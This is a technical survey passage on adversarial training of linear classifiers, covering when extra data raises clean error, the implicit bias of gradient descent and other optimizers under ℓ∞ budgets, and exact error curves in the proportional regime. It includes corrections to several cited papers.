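A single training point shows why. To protect a positive point at height μ, the learner must lower the step at that position to μ − ε. If ε exceeds 2μ, this is below −μ, and the classifier now labels the negative point at the same position positive. At a position with no training examples, the step stays at zero and both clean points are classified correctly. Every newly visited position therefore adds one clean error. The expected clean error is

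½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ),

which for N = 10 is 5% after one example and 33% after ten. The paper's proof omits the ½, although only one of the two points at each visited position is wrong. Its conclusion that the error rises is unaffected.

The robust error falls from 95% to 67% over the same ten examples. At an unvisited position, the adversary can push both points across the step, so both count as errors, while at a visited position only one does. The robust error is therefore exactly 1 minus the clean error. As with the linear loss, more data hurts on clean inputs because the learner gets better at resisting the adversary.

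The learner's initial accuracy comes from its rule for choosing among equally good classifiers. Before seeing any data at a position, it places the step at zero, which is ideal for clean data, and training can only move the step away. Min and colleagues describe the model as highly simplified and do not expect it to fit real problems.

### The simulations

The experiments with other losses do not depend on the lemma either.

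#### Counting errors with one feature

In one simulation, Min and colleagues use a single Gaussian feature with μ = σ = 1 and a classifier that predicts +1 when x exceeds a threshold. The adversary shifts positive examples down by ε and negative ones up by ε, and training picks the threshold with the fewest errors on the shifted data. Usually an interval of thresholds ties for the fewest errors. They break the tie either by picking a threshold at random from the interval or by picking the one closest to zero, which has the lowest true clean error.

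With either choice, the clean error rises with n if ε is greater than 1. It rises and then falls if ε is between 0.7 and 1, and it falls after the first three examples if ε is at most 0.5.

As before, once the budget ε exceeds μ, predicting the same class for every input makes fewer errors under attack than a threshold at zero. The learner therefore moves the threshold away from zero as it collects data, and the clean error approaches 50%.

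For budgets between 0.7 and 1, the best threshold under attack is still zero, so the rise in clean error does not come from correctly dropping a feature. Part of it probably comes from how the simulation handles ties. When a constant answer fits the training data best, the method places the threshold at the most extreme shifted example. Extremes move outwards as the sample grows, so the clean error rises until there is enough data to favour a threshold near zero. More data does temporarily hurt at budgets below the signal, an effect that is absent from the corrected linear-loss formula.

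#### A support vector machine

Min and colleagues next train a support vector machine on two simulated features, each with mean 1 and independent noise of variance 1, and measure the clean hinge loss. The loss falls as n grows when the budget is small, but rises with n once the budget passes a threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, well below the signal. They suggest that in more complicated models even a relatively weak adversary may make more data harmful.

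However, the hinge loss can rise without the error rising. The two features are interchangeable, so with unlimited data the trained weights must be equal. For every budget below 1 they are also positive, so the classifier makes the same predictions as the best ordinary rule, with a clean error of 7.9%. Only the scale of the weights differs. Without the small penalty on the weights, the clean hinge loss is 0.237 after robust training with a budget of 0.7 and 0.195 after ordinary training. Large weights increase the loss under attack, so robust training produces smaller ones, which leave more correctly classified clean examples short of the required margin of 1.

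The simulation therefore shows that more data can raise the clean hinge loss at a budget of 0.7, but not that the classifier makes more mistakes. In the limit, the clean error is as low as it can be.

#### Regression and the size of the features

The last simulation fits a line through the origin to data from y = w*x + e, where w* is the true slope and e is standard normal noise. It trains with the squared loss and measures test error as (w − w*)², where w is the trained slope. More data helps when the budget is small and hurts when it is large. The change happens between budgets of 0.6 and 0.8 when x is standard normal, and between 4 and 7 when x is 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5.

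Min and colleagues conclude that the Poisson data appear more robust. They suggest this is because Poisson values are whole numbers and so lie at least 1 apart, while Gaussian values get closer together as the sample grows.

A simpler explanation is the size of x. Multiplying every x and the budget by ten, and dividing the slope by ten, leaves all predictions and worst-case losses unchanged, so a budget is large or small only relative to x. The root mean square of x is 1 for the Gaussian data and √41, about 6.4, for the Poisson data. Dividing the Poisson thresholds by 6.4 gives a range of 0.62 to 1.09, which overlaps the Gaussian range of 0.6 to 0.8.

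## What training finds when the weights are not bounded, 2019 to 2026

With the linear loss, training increases the weights until they reach the limit set by the norm constraint. The hinge and logistic losses need no constraint, and the perturbation budget then determines whether the best weights are infinite, finite or zero. When the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, it approaches zero along many directions, and the training algorithm determines which classifier is learned.

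### Two thresholds for the budget

Leave out the intercept for now. A weight vector w classifies every training example robustly if every score margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Some w can do this for every budget below

γ = max over w ≠ 0 of minᵢ yᵢw·xᵢ / ‖w‖₁,

and none can do it at γ or above. This threshold is the best ℓ∞ margin that a linear classifier can have on its worst training example. If a plane through the origin separates the classes, a linear program computes it: γ is 1 divided by the smallest ‖w‖₁ that keeps every score margin at 1 or more.

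If ε is below γ, some w has robust margins that are all positive. Multiplying that w by a large enough number makes every robust margin as large as we like, so the logistic loss approaches zero without reaching it, and no finite w minimizes it. The hinge loss reaches zero at any w whose robust margins are all at least 1.

If ε is above γ, then for every w at least one example has a robust margin of −(ε − γ)‖w‖₁ or less. The loss on that example grows with the weights, so very large weights cannot be optimal and a finite minimizer exists. When ε equals γ, the logistic loss may or may not have a finite minimizer.

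*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves this split for the exponential loss. The paper also states that the finite minimizer is unique, but uniqueness can fail under an ℓ∞ budget. If two features are identical, moving weight from one to the other can leave the scores and ‖w‖₁ unchanged. The paper shows that above the threshold, worst-case training is equivalent to a penalty on ‖w‖₁. Its proof sets the penalty's coefficient to ε times the worst-case loss, but it should be ε times the clean loss.

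A second threshold determines when the learner gives up altogether. At w = 0 every margin is zero, so every example's loss has the same slope, −½ for the logistic loss and −1 for the hinge loss. Let u again be the average of the yᵢxᵢ. At the kink of ε‖w‖₁, the slope in each coordinate can take any value from −ε to ε. The subgradients of the robust empirical risk at w = 0 are therefore the vectors

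−s(u − v), with |vⱼ| ≤ ε for every j,

where s is ½ or 1. A convex function has a minimum exactly where zero is a subgradient, which here requires v = u. So w = 0 is optimal exactly when |uⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature.

A dataset with one feature and three examples, where yx equals 0.5, 1 and 3, shows all the cases. Here γ = 0.5 and u = 1.5.

| Budget | Robust margins for w > 0 | Best w, hinge loss | Best w, logistic loss |
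|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2w, 0.7w, 2.7w | any w ≥ 5 | none, the loss falls forever |
| 1 | −0.5w, 0, 2w | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | −1.1w, −0.6w, 1.4w | 0 | 0 |

The threshold γ never exceeds the other threshold, the largest |uⱼ|. By the minimax theorem, γ is also the smallest ℓ∞ norm among all weighted averages of the yᵢxᵢ, and the plain average u is one of these.

An intercept changes the condition under which w = 0 is optimal. With the logistic loss and w = 0, the best intercept is the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes. Repeating the calculation with this intercept shows that w = 0 is optimal exactly when the averages of the two classes differ by at most 2ε in every feature. This matches the earlier condition when the classes are the same size, and is more sensible when they are not, because adding a constant to a feature of every input no longer affects whether the condition holds.

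### The direction that gradient descent approaches

Below γ, the weights grow without limit under the logistic loss, but their direction can settle down. Without an adversary, gradient descent approaches the direction of the standard support vector machine, which maximizes the smallest score margin among all w with ‖w‖₂ = 1. Li and colleagues cite this result, from 2018, and extend it to adversarial training. Under an ℓ∞ budget, they conclude, gradient descent approaches the w that solves

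max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of minᵢ (yᵢw·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁).

This is the robust maximum-margin classifier. Equivalently, it minimizes ‖w‖₂ among all w whose robust margins are at least 1.

This happens because both losses shrink exponentially for large margins. Once the weight vector is long, the examples with the smallest robust margins have by far the largest gradients, so further steps mostly raise those margins. The ℓ2 norm appears because gradient descent is steepest descent with respect to that norm. With the hinge loss, gradient descent stops once every robust margin reaches 1, so it need not approach this direction. Adding a vanishingly small penalty on ‖w‖₂² would select it.

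The solution comes from soft-thresholding a weighted average z of the yᵢxᵢ, in which only the examples with the smallest robust margin have nonzero weight. The solution for the linear loss under an ℓ2 constraint also comes from soft-thresholding, but of the plain average u.

#### An example in two dimensions

Training under ℓ∞ perturbations does not always find the classifier with the best ℓ∞ margin. Li and colleagues show this with two points, (10, 1) labelled +1 and (−10, −1) labelled −1. Both have yx = (10, 1), so z = (10, 1) and γ = 10. The ordinary direction points at the positive example. With ε = 0.5, once both weights are positive, every gradient step adds a positive multiple of (9.5, 0.5), so the weights turn towards that direction, which is closer to the first axis than the ordinary one.

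| Budget | Limiting direction | Angle to first axis | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | 5.7° | 9.18 |
| 0.5 | (9.5, 0.5) | 3.0° | 9.55 |
| 0.9 | (9.1, 0.1) | 0.6° | 9.90 |
| 1 to just under 10 | (1, 0) | 0° | 10 |

As the budget ε grows, the limit moves from the ordinary direction to the one with the best ℓ∞ margin. Here it reaches that direction when ε is a tenth of the threshold γ, but in general it may not do so until ε approaches γ. A small budget therefore barely changes the classifier, even after unlimited training.

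The paper's own ℓ∞ simulation uses four other points, for which the ordinary and robust directions are both (0, 1). The simulation shows that gradient descent converges, but with these points it could not have shown a difference between the two directions.

#### The smoothing in the ℓ∞ proof

The standard proof needs a bound on how quickly the gradient changes, which the kinks in ‖w‖₁ rule out. Li and colleagues replace each |wⱼ| with √(wⱼ² + λ), which has no kink when λ is positive. They prove convergence for every fixed λ, then let λ go to zero and call it "natural to conclude" that the result carries over. This does not prove the result at λ = 0, because the allowed step size also shrinks to zero with λ.

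The conclusion is still plausible. The smoothed norm exceeds ‖w‖₁ by at most d√λ, however large the weights become, so smoothing changes the exponential loss only by a bounded factor, while the differences in margin that determine the direction of the weights grow without limit.

For the other norms, the guarantee bounds 1 minus the cosine of the angle to the limit by a constant times ln n/ln t after t steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves this bound. In November 2026, Feng and Paudice analyzed ℓ∞ logistic regression, including the kinks in its loss, and improved on this rate. They note that the earlier result needs step sizes of order e^(−Θ(√d)). If the constant in the exponent were 1, the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would require a step size below 10⁻¹².

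### Faster convergence under an ℓ2 budget

With an ℓ2 budget, the adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₂ from the margin, which is the same for every w of length 1. For every budget below the threshold, adversarial training therefore converges to the same direction as ordinary training, but faster.

For one example with the exponential loss and an ℓ2 threshold of γ₂, the loss under attack along the best direction is e^(−(γ₂ − ε)‖w‖₂), so after t steps the length of the weights is roughly ln t/(γ₂ − ε). When ε is 90% of γ₂, they are about ten times as long as without an adversary. Li and colleagues prove that the part of w perpendicular to the limit direction stays bounded, so the angle between w and that direction shrinks as w grows. If the budget ε approaches the threshold at a suitable rate as the planned number of steps T grows, their bound on the error in direction shrinks roughly as 1/√T instead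 of 1/ln T. The clean training loss also falls much faster. These results concern the training set, and approaching the ordinary classifier faster does not make it more accurate on new data.

In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), Charles, Wright and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, also for ℓ2 attacks. They prove that the robust logistic loss falls at least as fast as a constant times (ln t)²/t. Adversarial training reaches an ℓ2 margin of ε in a number of steps at most polynomial in n and 1/(γ₂ − ε), whereas ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many.

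The paper's example of slow ordinary training has a single input, (1, 0), and starts from the weights (0, c). Gradient descent never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like ln t. The paper states that the ℓ2 margin stays below a target τ for e^(c/(1−τ)) steps. This overstates the count, because the margin is ln t/√((ln t)² + c²), which reaches τ after about e^(cτ/√(1−τ²)) steps. For c = 5 and τ = 0.9, that is about 30,000 steps rather than 5 × 10²¹. The corrected count is still exponential, so the paper's conclusion holds. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.9 and a step size of 1 reaches the same target from the same starting weights in seven steps.

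This result depends on gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that, in each round, fits an arbitrary separating plane to all the perturbed examples collected so far. In the worst case, this learner can keep producing planes with a small margin for a number of rounds exponential in d.

Their simplest algorithm changes the weights only when an example's robust margin is zero or negative, by adding yx − εw/‖w‖₂. If no input is longer than 1, it stops after at most ((1 + ε)/(γ₂ − ε))² changes. The argument also works for an ℓ∞ budget, with ε sign(w) in place of εw/‖w‖₂. The bound becomes

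((1 + ε√d)/ρ)²,

where ρ is the smallest robust margin of the robust maximum-margin classifier. The factor √d appears because the worst corner of the adversary's box lies at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre.

### Other optimizers find other classifiers

Gradient descent favours a large margin relative to ‖w‖₂, while other training algorithms favour other norms. Work on this has continued into 2026, mostly for training without an adversary. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient, maximizes the smallest score margin relative to ‖w‖∞. In papers on optimizers, the "ℓ∞ margin" is this ratio, but the ℓ∞ margin that measures robustness is the score margin divided by ‖w‖₁.

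In the example with yx = (10, 1), sign descent approaches the direction (1, 1), which withstands a perturbation budget of 5.5, while the direction found by gradient descent withstands 9.18. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) note in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that AdaBoost, a widely used boosting method, converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to ‖w‖₁. In the example, that classifier is (1, 0), which withstands any budget below 10 even though it was trained without an adversary.

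Adam, the standard optimizer in deep learning, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, plus a small stability constant that prevents division by zero. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam has the same limit as gradient descent when this constant is fixed and positive, but maximizes the margin relative to ‖w‖∞ without it. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the gradient-descent limit when each step uses one example, but not when each step uses the full dataset. The limit of Signum, a form of sign descent with momentum, does not depend on the batch size. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's limit also depends on the learning-rate schedule.

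If the same pattern holds in worst-case training, an optimizer that favors small ‖w‖₁ would approach the best ℓ∞ margin at every budget below γ, because the adversary's term is constant at fixed ‖w‖₁. Sign descent would keep the weights dense over a wider range of budgets. In the example, its weight direction would stay at (1, 1) until the budget reached 1, whereas gradient descent begins to turn at any positive budget.

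### When fitting mislabelled examples does little harm

A classifier that fits every training example robustly also fits the mislabelled ones. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that this can be nearly harmless. Their data have class means ±μ and independent noise, and a fraction η of both the training and test labels is wrong. The number of features d must exceed a large multiple of n², up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of training examples. If ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d, and the perturbation budget is small enough, both the clean and the robust error approach η.

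With so many features, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the learner can fit a mislabeled example by adding a small multiple of its noise vector to the weights. This hardly affects the scores of new inputs.

The theorems cover ℓp budgets for finite p. For ℓ∞, the evidence is a simulation with 50 training examples, 10% wrong labels, equal means and a budget of 0.01. The training error reached zero in every setting. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, the clean and robust errors fell towards 10% as d grew. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.2, they fell at first and then rose.

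The adversary here is weak. With 1,000 features and ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.3, each mean is 0.25, so a budget of 0.01 can remove only 4% of it. The supplement to the conference version by Chen, Cao and Gu (2023) uses budgets up to 0.02, or 8% of each mean. In this design the individual means shrink as features are added, so any fixed budget eventually exceeds them. With the same ‖μ‖₂, the means fall to 0.01 at ten billion features. Overfitting can therefore stay benign under ℓ∞ attacks in the limit only if the budget shrinks too.

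### Harm without any wrong labels

In 2021, Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues found the opposite in a different design, in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their inputs are standard normal, and the label is always the sign of the first feature. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and a ridge penalty λ‖w‖₂². As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches the robust maximum-margin classifier.

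Once the classifier robustly fitted every training example, reducing λ much further substantially raised both the clean and the robust error. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect, so stopping early helped.

The harm remained when Donhauser and colleagues barred the adversary from changing the first feature, so it can occur without label noise from the adversary. Without that restriction, the perturbation can push about 8% of the examples across the true boundary, because their first feature is within 0.1 of zero. The true rule misclassifies these examples once they cross, so a learner that must fit them has to memorize them through irrelevant features.

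The difference appears to be between the smallest margin and the average margin. With 1,000 examples, the true rule's smallest score margin is typically only about 0.001, because some example always lies close to the boundary. Training increases that margin by adding a little of many examples' noise to the weights, which raises ‖w‖₁ relative to ‖w‖₂ and makes the classifier more vulnerable.

A strong ridge penalty keeps the weights small enough that the logistic loss is almost linear. The learner then soft-thresholds the plain average u. In this design, u is about 0.8 for the first feature and has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for each of the others. A budget of 0.1 eliminates all but about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant features, and the resulting rule has a clean error of about 2%.

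The design also helps explain why Chen, Cao and Gu saw so little harm. With equal means, the ideal rule spreads its weight evenly, so the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is already at its maximum and memorizing noise cannot raise it. Donhauser and colleagues used a design whose ideal rule relies on a single feature, so any memorized noise raises the ratio. The two studies also differ in their numbers of examples and features, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

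Donhauser and colleagues found that flipping some training labels could lower the robust error of unpenalized training. With enough wrong labels, no classifier fits every example robustly, so training converges to a finite minimizer instead of the maximum-margin direction. They did not recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better. They also derived exact limits for the errors as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

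### Adversarial training that raises the robust error

Donhauser and colleagues compare two ways of training against the adversary. Clarysse and colleagues prove that adversarial training can do worse under attack than ordinary training. In their model, the first feature is r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones. All other features are noise, and there are more of them than examples. The adversary can change only the first feature, by up to ε < r/2, so the rule that uses this feature alone never makes a mistake.

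With few examples, the noise features also separate the training set. One of their simulations has r = 12, 1,000 features, 50 examples and noise of variance 1. Some direction in the noise features then separates the training examples with an ℓ2 margin of about 4.4. The maximum-margin classifier weights the first feature and this noise direction in the proportion 6 to 4.4. Training with a budget of 4.5 reduces the first feature from 6 to 1.5, so the proportion becomes 1.5 to 4.4. The classifier therefore relies less on the feature under attack, which is the only useful one.

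When the attack also has a budget of 4.5, their formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also raises the clean error from almost zero to about 2%. The theorem also covers ℓ1 attacks with the same budget, because the worst such perturbation again changes the first feature.

They observed the same reversal with neural networks trained on small sets of images. In one experiment, on subsets of CIFAR-10, the adversary covered a square of 2 × 2 pixels. In another, the adversary brightened or darkened birds in photographs, and adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than 200 training images. With more data, adversarial training helped in both experiments.

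An ℓ∞ adversary reverses the result on the same linear data, because it can perturb the noise features too. With 50 examples, the average of yx in each noise feature has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest of the 999 averages is typically about 0.5. The minimax formula for γ therefore implies that no combination of noise features can separate the examples robustly at a budget of 0.6. The robust maximum-margin classifier gives every noise feature zero weight and makes no errors under attack. The ordinary classifier spreads weight over all 999 noise features, and the same attack makes it wrong on nearly every input.

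## Exact error curves with many features and samples, 2020 to 2026

Whether adversarial training helps or harms often depends on the number of examples per feature. Several groups have calculated this dependence exactly for Gaussian data by letting the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, which is known as the proportional regime. The learner never has enough data in this regime to estimate every mean accurately, but the error of the trained classifier becomes predictable as d and n grow.

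### Why the error settles

In the two-Gaussian model with Σ = I, the robust error of a rule w depends only on w·μ, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁. Each is computed from a sum over d features, so chance differences between features average out as d grows. If the weights are independent normal numbers, ‖w‖₁ typically varies between draws by about 4% with 400 features and 0.4% with 40,000. Trained weights are not independent, because each one depends on the whole training set, so a theorem is needed to show that the three quantities still vary little between large training sets with the same n/d. When they do, those training sets give nearly the same error.

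### How the budget must shrink

If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, and the adversary lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. For dense, normally distributed weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖w‖₂. If ε stayed fixed as d grew, the attack would eventually overwhelm any such classifier, and if ε shrank faster than 1/√d, the attack would have no effect in the limit. The margin reduction stays comparable to the score's standard deviation when ε = ε₀/√d, with the scaled budget ε₀ fixed. At ε₀ = 0.5, the adversary can move each feature by 0.025 when d = 400 and by 0.0025 when d = 40,000.

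If w gives equal weight to k features and none to the rest, the adversary removes only ε₀√(k/d) standard deviations of the score.

The notation for the budget varies between papers. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi normally set it to a multiple of the size of μ in the adversary's norm, but they use ε₀/√d for their ℓ∞ curves, because the largest of d normally distributed means shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write n for the number of features and m for the number of examples, so their budget is ε/√n. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, print a condition that would let an ℓ∞ budget grow like √d. They appear to have swapped the adversary's norm with its dual, and correcting this gives ε₀/√d again. Vilucchio, Zdeborová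 and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give each feature a standard deviation of 1/√d and make the budget proportional to 1/d, which is the same scaling relative to the spread of the features.

### A case that needs no theorem

For the rule that uses the plain average u of the yᵢxᵢ as its weights, the limits follow directly. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi draw each mean from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so ‖μ‖₂ is close to 1. Each entry of u is the true mean plus noise of variance 1/n. In the limit, u·μ = 1, ‖u‖₂ = √(1 + d/n) and ‖u‖₁/√d = 0.8√(1 + d/n), which gives

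clean error = Φ(−1/√(1 + d/n)) and robust error = Φ(−1/√(1 + d/n) + 0.8ε₀).

| Examples per feature | Clean error | Robust error, ε₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 37.9% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 17.0% | 29.0% |
| unlimited | 15.9% | 27.4% |

More data moves u closer to μ but doesn't make it sparser, so the adversary always removes 0.4 standard deviations of the score. Averaging doesn't reach the lowest possible robust error even with unlimited data. That minimum, calculated from the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, is 25.9% here.

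### From the closed form to a few unknowns

With the hinge or logistic loss there is no explicit formula for the trained weights. The analysis is possible because the closed form turns the minimax problem into a single minimization over w:

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢw·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁).

In the first of three steps, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi introduce a variable vᵢ for each score margin and a multiplier uᵢ that forces vᵢ to equal yᵢw·xᵢ. The noise in the data then appears only in u·Zw, where Z is an n × d matrix of independent standard normal entries.

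Second, they apply the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, an extension of an inequality by Yehoram Gordon. It lets them replace u·Zw with

‖w‖₂ g·u + ‖u‖₂ h·w,

where g is a vector of n standard normal numbers and h a vector of d. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, this replaces a million random numbers with 2,000. The new problem has a different solution on any particular dataset, but in the limit the quantities that determine the error are the same.

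Third, g and h enter only through sums whose fluctuations average out, so the problem reduces to an optimization over a few scalars. When no classifier fits every training example robustly, there are six main unknowns. Three determine both errors: the component of w along μ, the length of the rest of w, and ‖w‖₁/√d. The other three are auxiliary variables from the derivation. Taheri and colleagues reach an equivalent problem with eight unknowns, in which the same three quantities determine the errors.

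The ℓ∞ adversary complicates the proof because ‖w‖₁ appears inside every example's loss, so the problem does not split into one part per feature. Rotating the data also changes ‖w‖₁, so the answer depends on how μ is spread over the features as well as on its length. Without an adversary, or with an ℓ2 adversary and Σ = I, only the length matters, because one can rotate the data until μ lies along the first axis.

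### A threshold in the number of examples

Some linear classifier fits every example in a dataset robustly if the budget is below the best ℓ∞ margin. In the proportional regime, this condition becomes a threshold in n/d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that such a classifier exists with probability approaching 1 below the threshold and approaching 0 above it. In their theorem they write the threshold as a minimum, which would always be zero, but they correctly use a maximum in the examples that follow.

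When ‖μ‖₂ = 1, the threshold is about 3.7 examples per feature without an adversary. With normally distributed means and a scaled ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, it falls to about 1.9. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowers it to about 1.5.

Below the threshold, the theory describes the robust maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches, and above it the finite minimizer.

### The curves for ℓ∞ training

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compared their predictions with gradient descent on 400 features, averaging 100 runs per point, and found close agreement. They plotted accuracy against the budget, using the same budget in training and testing.

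At 0.5 examples per feature, the data are robustly separable at every budget tested, and a larger budget only lowers clean accuracy. With more examples per feature, clean accuracy falls at first, starts to rise once the budget is too large for a perfect robust fit, and later falls again. The peak comes at a smaller budget when there are more examples. Robust accuracy falls almost linearly with the budget while the data are robustly separable, but beyond that range the shape of the curve depends on the number of examples per feature.

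Under ℓ2 attacks, clean accuracy stays flat while the data are separable and then rises. It stays flat because the limiting direction is the same at every budget in that range. The two norms probably differ because they produce different classifiers just below the budget that sets all weights to zero, where the loss is nearly linear. There, the ℓ2 learner returns almost exactly the plain average u, which is a good rule for this data, while the ℓ∞ learner soft-thresholds u so heavily that only a few features remain.

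In the ℓ2 experiments of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, the plain average had better robust accuracy than adversarial training, though usually by little. Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training overtook averaging once the attack budget passed a threshold that depended on n/d.

Taheri and colleagues let the training budget differ from the attacker's. They used the hinge loss with a very small ridge penalty and 200 features, and tested against scaled attack budgets of 0.5 and 0.9. The best training budget was usually larger than the attacker's, especially when data were scarce, and it decreased as n/d grew. With unlimited data, training with the attacker's budget is optimal, because among all w with the same ‖w‖₂, the one that maximizes w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ has both the lowest expected robust loss and the lowest robust error.

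In their curves, the effect of adversarial training on clean error depends on the number of examples per feature. With very few, the training budget made no visible difference. Adversarial training lowered the clean error at intermediate ratios and raised it when data was plentiful. It thus acts partly as regularization, which helps only while the learner is still fitting noise.

Both errors fall steadily as n/d grows, with no double descent in either paper. The curves of Taheri and colleagues have a second sharp drop just after the separability threshold.

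### One cloud instead of two

Later papers mostly use another data model. The inputs form a single Gaussian cloud around zero, and the label is the sign of w*·x, sometimes with noise, where w* is a fixed weight vector called the teacher. Without noise, the clean error is the angle between w and w* divided by 180°.

Adversarial training seems to help less in this model. Taheri and colleagues found that changing the training budget barely improved the robust error at a fixed n/d, whereas more data lowered both errors considerably.

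*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right without the attack but wrong under it. The table gives both errors for an attack that lowers every margin by half a standard deviation of the score.

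| Angle between w and w* | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33.3% | 21.3% | 54.6% |
| 30° | 16.7% | 25.3% | 41.9% |
| 0° | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

The boundary error grows as w approaches the teacher, because a more accurate rule gives more correct answers that the adversary can flip, but the total error falls at every step in the table. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the learner has to balance the two errors. (The 2024 paper by Vilucchio and colleagues reverses the direction in which both errors change.) A real conflict arises only when turning w towards the teacher also lets the adversary remove more of the margin.

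Tanner and colleagues study when this happens, for attacks confined to an ellipsoid instead of a box. The margin then shrinks by ε√(wᵀAw), where the matrix A describes the directions in which the adversary can change the input most. A second matrix describes the perturbations used in training, so the learner can choose which features to defend. All their results use an ℓ2 penalty on the weights.

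If all features are of one type, training against the attack changes the clean and robust errors by at most a constant times d/n compared with ordinary training, so any benefit vanishes as n/d grows. In this case the attack is an ordinary ℓ2 attack, so the teacher's direction minimizes both errors, and training with any budget approaches that direction given enough samples. This argument does not apply to an ℓ∞ budget.

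With two types of feature, one more vulnerable than the other, the choice of defence matters even with unlimited data. Defending the vulnerable features more strongly lowers the boundary error but raises the clean error, so their sum can rise or fall. Defending all features equally worked well, because the vulnerable ones still benefit most. Enough adversarial training removes the boundary error completely when an attack targets directions unrelated to the teacher. If the attack targets the teacher's own direction, one training budget is best, and the learner has to find it by validation.

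The paper also gives a condition under which a defence that raises the clean error still lowers the robust error, and states that every sufficiently weak attack meets it. The claim about weak attacks can't be right, because the robust error approaches the clean error as the attack's budget approaches zero.

### Which penalty suits an ℓ∞ attack

The complexity bounds from 2018 to 2020 favour an ℓ1 constraint against an ℓ∞ adversary, but they don't determine which penalty gives the lowest error. Vilucchio and colleagues answered this question in 2024 by adding a penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ʳ to the worst-case loss and calculating the exact errors for different values of r, with λ tuned separately for each. The teacher's weights are dense and normally distributed, which favours r = 2 when there is no attack.

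At a scaled budget of 0.2, the ℓ1 penalty (r = 1) gave lower robust error than r = 2 or r = 3 when examples were scarce. Its advantage over the ℓ2 penalty was largest at large budgets and small n/d.

The advantage comes from the boundary error, which approaches zero as n/d does only under the ℓ1 penalty. A strong ℓ1 penalty leaves few nonzero weights, so the attack can remove little of the margin. The ℓ1 norm that the adversary puts inside the loss isn't enough by itself. With 0.1 examples per feature and ε₀ = 0.2, the noise in a feature's average is about 16 times the budget, so soft-thresholding at the budget would remove few features.

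With almost no data, the benefit has little practical use. A dense rule is then close to random, with a clean error of 50%. An attack with ε₀ = 0.2 raises its error to about 56%, while the sparse rule's error stays near 50%. The comparison becomes useful at moderate ratios, where the classifier has learned something.

With as many examples as features, the best ℓr penalty moved smoothly from r = 2 to r = 1 as the perturbation budget grew. If the true weights were sparse, the ℓ1 penalty should be best over a wider range of budgets, because it would also improve clean accuracy.

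### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

In the last row of the table on boundary errors, a classifier identical to the teacher has a robust error of 38.3%, although it labels every input correctly. The adversary pushes 38.3% of the inputs across the true boundary, which changes their correct labels. The usual robust error still uses the old labels, so it counts the classifier's correct answers on these inputs as errors.

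In 2026, Vilucchio and colleagues excluded such attacks by requiring w*·δ = 0, which leaves the teacher's score exactly as it was. For a linear classifier, the adversary can then reduce the margin by

ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw*‖₁,

compared with ε‖w‖₁ for the unrestricted attack. Any part of w that is a multiple of w* no longer adds to the damage, because the adversary cannot exploit it without changing the teacher's score.

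Suppose w* = (1, 1) and w = (2, 1). An unrestricted adversary lowers both features of a positive example and reduces the margin by 3ε. A restricted adversary must raise one feature by as much as it lowers the other. Its best attack is δ = (−ε, ε), which reduces the margin by only ε. Without label noise, the restricted attack at budget ε therefore has the same effect as the unrestricted attack at ε/3.

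For dense weights in the proportional regime, the corresponding factor is the sine of the angle between w and w*. In the table's examples, the restriction lowers the robust error from 54.6% to 51.7% at 60° and from 41.9% to 28.2% at 30°. At 0° the error is zero.

The two measures are therefore close when data are scarce and diverge as the learner improves. Vilucchio and colleagues found this pattern for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, both in theory and in simulations with 500 features. But with a dense teacher and a fixed n/d, no learner matches the teacher exactly, so some vulnerability remains.

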